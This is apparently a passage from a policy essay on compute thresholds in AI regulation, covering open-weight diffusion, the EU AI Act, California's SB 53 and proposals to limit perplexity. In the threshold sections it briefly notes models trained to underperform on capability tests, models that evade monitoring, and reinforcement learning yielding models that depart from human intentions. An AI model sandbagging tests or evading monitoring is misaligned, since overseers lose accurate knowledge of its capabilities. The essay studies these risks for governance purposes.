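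Cheaper training alone would not have closed the gap so fast. If the cost of training falls eightfold a year, it falls by a factor of only about 2.3 in under five months. At that rate, Anthropic's more than tenfold advantage in compute spending would take at least 13 months to close. Zhipu may have put a larger share of its compute into one model, or gained from distillation. It also had the model practise cyber tasks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model and adds that cyber capability grew faster than the company expected. So a follower can acquire a dangerous capability without paying for a new pre-training run, and its developers may not anticipate it.

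It is harder to judge whether defenders used their months well. Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix, and Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks before users receive them. However, Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

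Z.ai objects to restricting access. It argues that small security teams and open-source software developers also need advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Under Project Glasswing, only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, so other teams could not check their own software with it. Critics reply that Z.ai's safeguards are hard to enforce once people can download and alter its model.

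### Harms that need little compute

For some harms, the critical period has already passed. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND paper, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for over 5,000 open-source language models and found that the model size needed to reach a given modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the compute needed to run campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, each modelled on a real case, and found that nearly all would run on consumer-grade hardware. Common legitimate uses, such as predicting protein structures, need more compute than these campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop those uses.

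Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Experiments on people suggest that the models can carry out parts of them. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. More compute would allow larger campaigns, but Puri argues that a campaign's size is a poor guide to its damage. The simulated disinformation campaign matches the size of one around the Brexit vote, which had 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

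Pilz and colleagues could reply that they allowed for some harms that don't need a large budget. They claimed only that most new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models that are expensive to train. Shrinking models also fit their prediction that capabilities spread, although Puri measures the cost of running a model and they measure the cost of training one. But they would have to concede that oversight of the largest developers does little about models that already run on a laptop. For those, Puri recommends defensive AI and safeguards on the materials an attacker would need, much as the 2023 paper does. Puri also shares that paper's doubt about defense in biology, where designing a weapon may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population.

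## Compute thresholds as a first filter

To follow most of the 2023 paper's recommendations, governments need to know which models to examine. One way to choose them is a *compute threshold*, a set number of training operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Heim and Koessler wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the detailed case for such thresholds.

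### From compute to risk

Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and capabilities can jump while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

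They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. Test results, rather than the amount of compute, should generally determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary. EU law already takes a similar approach by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create.

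A developer can calculate training compute before a model exists, from the planned model size and amount of data. Outsiders can also check compute more easily than capabilities, because a cloud provider can see how much a customer has used without seeing the model. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they require an existing model, are expensive, and cannot easily prove that a capability is absent.

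Compute thresholds are also hard to game. A developer can get around capability tests by choosing ones its model will fail, or by training the model to underperform on them. But if it cuts compute to stay under a threshold, it will generally get a weaker model unless its algorithms improve. And since a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million in 2024, a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups.

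Heim and Koessler don't want most AI rules to depend on compute. Discrimination by hiring software, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems arise with models of any size. They are also unsure whether thresholds work for specialised biological tools, which need little compute and depend more on good data.

### The thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

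President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 of 2025 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it covered models distilled from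 a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

### Which way to move the line

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because it thinks that models trained with that much compute may be dangerous. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers can get the same capability from about 10^25 operations after 2.1 years, or after 1.3 years if the improvement is sixfold. To keep covering models with that capability, the government has to lower the threshold tenfold by then.

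A lower threshold covers smaller developers, which is a reason to leave the threshold where it is or even raise it. The table shows this effect for threefold algorithmic progress, using Heim and Koessler's figures that 10^26 operations cost $70 million and that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

| Where the line is after 2.1 years | Cost of a training run at the line | Operations that the same capability needed at the start |
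|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^26 | $35 million | 10^27 |
| Falls to 10^25, to keep catching the same capability | $3.5 million | 10^26 |
| Rises to 2 × 10^26, to keep the same cost | $70 million | 2 × 10^27 |

The government cannot hold both the capability and the cost constant. Because of the access effect, more developers become able to reach a given capability, so a law aimed at that capability has to cover more of them.

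Better algorithms make each operation more useful but no cheaper, so they don't by themselves bring more developers over a fixed compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler sometimes write as if they would. Unless better algorithms also persuade developers to spend more, small developers come into scope only when the regulator lowers the threshold. Cheaper hardware does bring more developers over a fixed threshold, but paying less for 10^26 training operations doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous.

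This is why they object to the wording of Article 51(3), which tells the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". They suspect a misunderstanding if "increased hardware efficiency" means cheaper computing. Cheaper computing can justify raising the thresholds to limit the burden on small firms and the cost of oversight, but the government then accepts more risk. They also fault the article for omitting two other reasons to change the thresholds: better knowledge of which models are dangerous and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

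The rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a regulator needs to lower a compute threshold. If defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, a capability that looked alarming in one year may matter less two years later, and the threshold could stay where it is or rise. Regulators could also lower it more slowly if they learn that models they covered as a precaution are harmless.

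A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest model, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the biggest training run so far. This threshold would cover the leading developers, who usually reach new capabilities first, but it would release older capabilities from oversight just as they spread to more developers. A government that wants early warning of new dangers would therefore prefer it, while one that wants to track a known danger would need to use a fixed threshold and lower it over time. The EU and US both chose fixed thresholds that officials could update. Heim and Koessler think officials should review them at least every couple of months.

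### What counts as training compute

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws described performance as a function of pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The largest fine-tuning share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies also fine-tune models that others trained, and measuring and reporting compute again for every version would be impractical.

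They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute to train it. But they expected post-training to improve all models, and thought it was unlikely to make a model better than others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

The 1% figure soon went out of date. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it announced that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 show the effect on capabilities. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. The later o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that gain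 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

Better pre-training raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. These results don't quite disprove the prediction about overtaking, because the scores come without compute figures and GPT-4.5 also had some post-training. But they suggest that pre-training compute is a poor guide to the finished model's capabilities. GLM-5.3 is further evidence of this, since its makers credited all its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

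Current rules count compute used for more than pre-training. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also address the practical concern about small modifications. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

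Counting all compute has limited benefit. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, including it doubles the total, which is equivalent to only five to eight months of algorithmic progress at three- to sixfold a year. The larger problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pre-training, but a threshold based on total compute counts them equally.

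### Effective compute and perplexity

A regulator could try to correct for better algorithms by measuring effective compute instead of raw operations. Heim and Koessler thought this approach was promising for research and useful inside companies, but advised regulators against it. Calculating effective compute requires choosing a performance metric and deciding whether to apply it before or after post-training, and researchers had not agreed on either choice. Outsiders would need confidential information to check the result, and publishing the result could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals.

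In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure, *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Better algorithms and more compute both lower perplexity, so it reflects algorithmic progress that a count of operations does not capture.

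Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements and proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, a drawback Heim and Koessler had warned about. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures used to set limits. A commentator from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, doubted that it was exactly right for this purpose but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to drive so much of the recent acceleration.

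Pachocki named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Figures from different labs are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any test that tells a developer what to do.
- It misses progress outside pre-training.
- Nobody knows the lowest value it can reach.

Larsen and colleagues add that developers can game a limit on perplexity. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have terrible perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They would welcome such a limit but prefer other ways of slowing development.

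Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to a limit on loss. Such a limit ignores reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could easily avoid it by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

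The exchange mostly supports the 2024 advice, because labs still have no shared way of measuring performance and know a model's actual loss only after training it. But Heim and Koessler rated loss, like compute, as hard to manipulate, and Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues have the better argument on this point. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit based on loss gives them a reason to make it look high.

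Pachocki also wants the measure to do more than serve as a first filter. A limit that developers must not cross needs a much better measure than a notification threshold, which can be crude because a mistake leads only to some paperwork and testing. This may be why Pachocki and Kaplan both want to combine loss with other measures.

### Frontier models below the line

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In an earlier note quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model, but that future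 models would be much bigger.

Under California's law, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The law still covers Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above that threshold, because training one frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of the models that fall below California's.

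On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because developers with small, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then save a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10^26. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so Nesov's guess may also be too high. Regulators have a similar problem, because outsiders can verify compute only if cloud providers or developers give them the records.

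Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, predicted in July 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast, and pointed out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them. They argued that a first filter needs only a rough correlation between compute and risk, because better tests follow, and that officials can update the threshold.

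Their reply works well for models that exceed the threshold but turn out to be harmless, since testing corrects the mistake. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. Updating the threshold helps only if officials know that such models exist, and Kaplan's disclosure came near the end of the year in which Anthropic released the models. The Commission can designate smaller models, which partly addresses the problem in the EU, but California defines frontier models by compute alone.

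In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan raised a different objection. They argued that laws should select companies instead of models, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development. A spending test would cover Anthropic however little compute each Claude model required, and it would also address risks that arise inside the company before any release. It fits the 2023 argument that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. Like any high compute threshold, it would do little about a small company that later copies one of those capabilities.

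California now has to decide whether to change its compute threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, according to the statutory text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected the fixed threshold to cover more and more developers as computing advanced. Kaplan's figures point to the opposite problem, that models at the frontier fall below it.

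The revenue test makes it easier for California to lower the compute threshold, because the state would no longer need a high one to protect small firms. At 10^25 operations, the law would cover more developers, but those with revenue under $500 million would still be exempt from the heaviest duties. The drawback is that a small firm that trains a dangerous model would have only the lighter duties.
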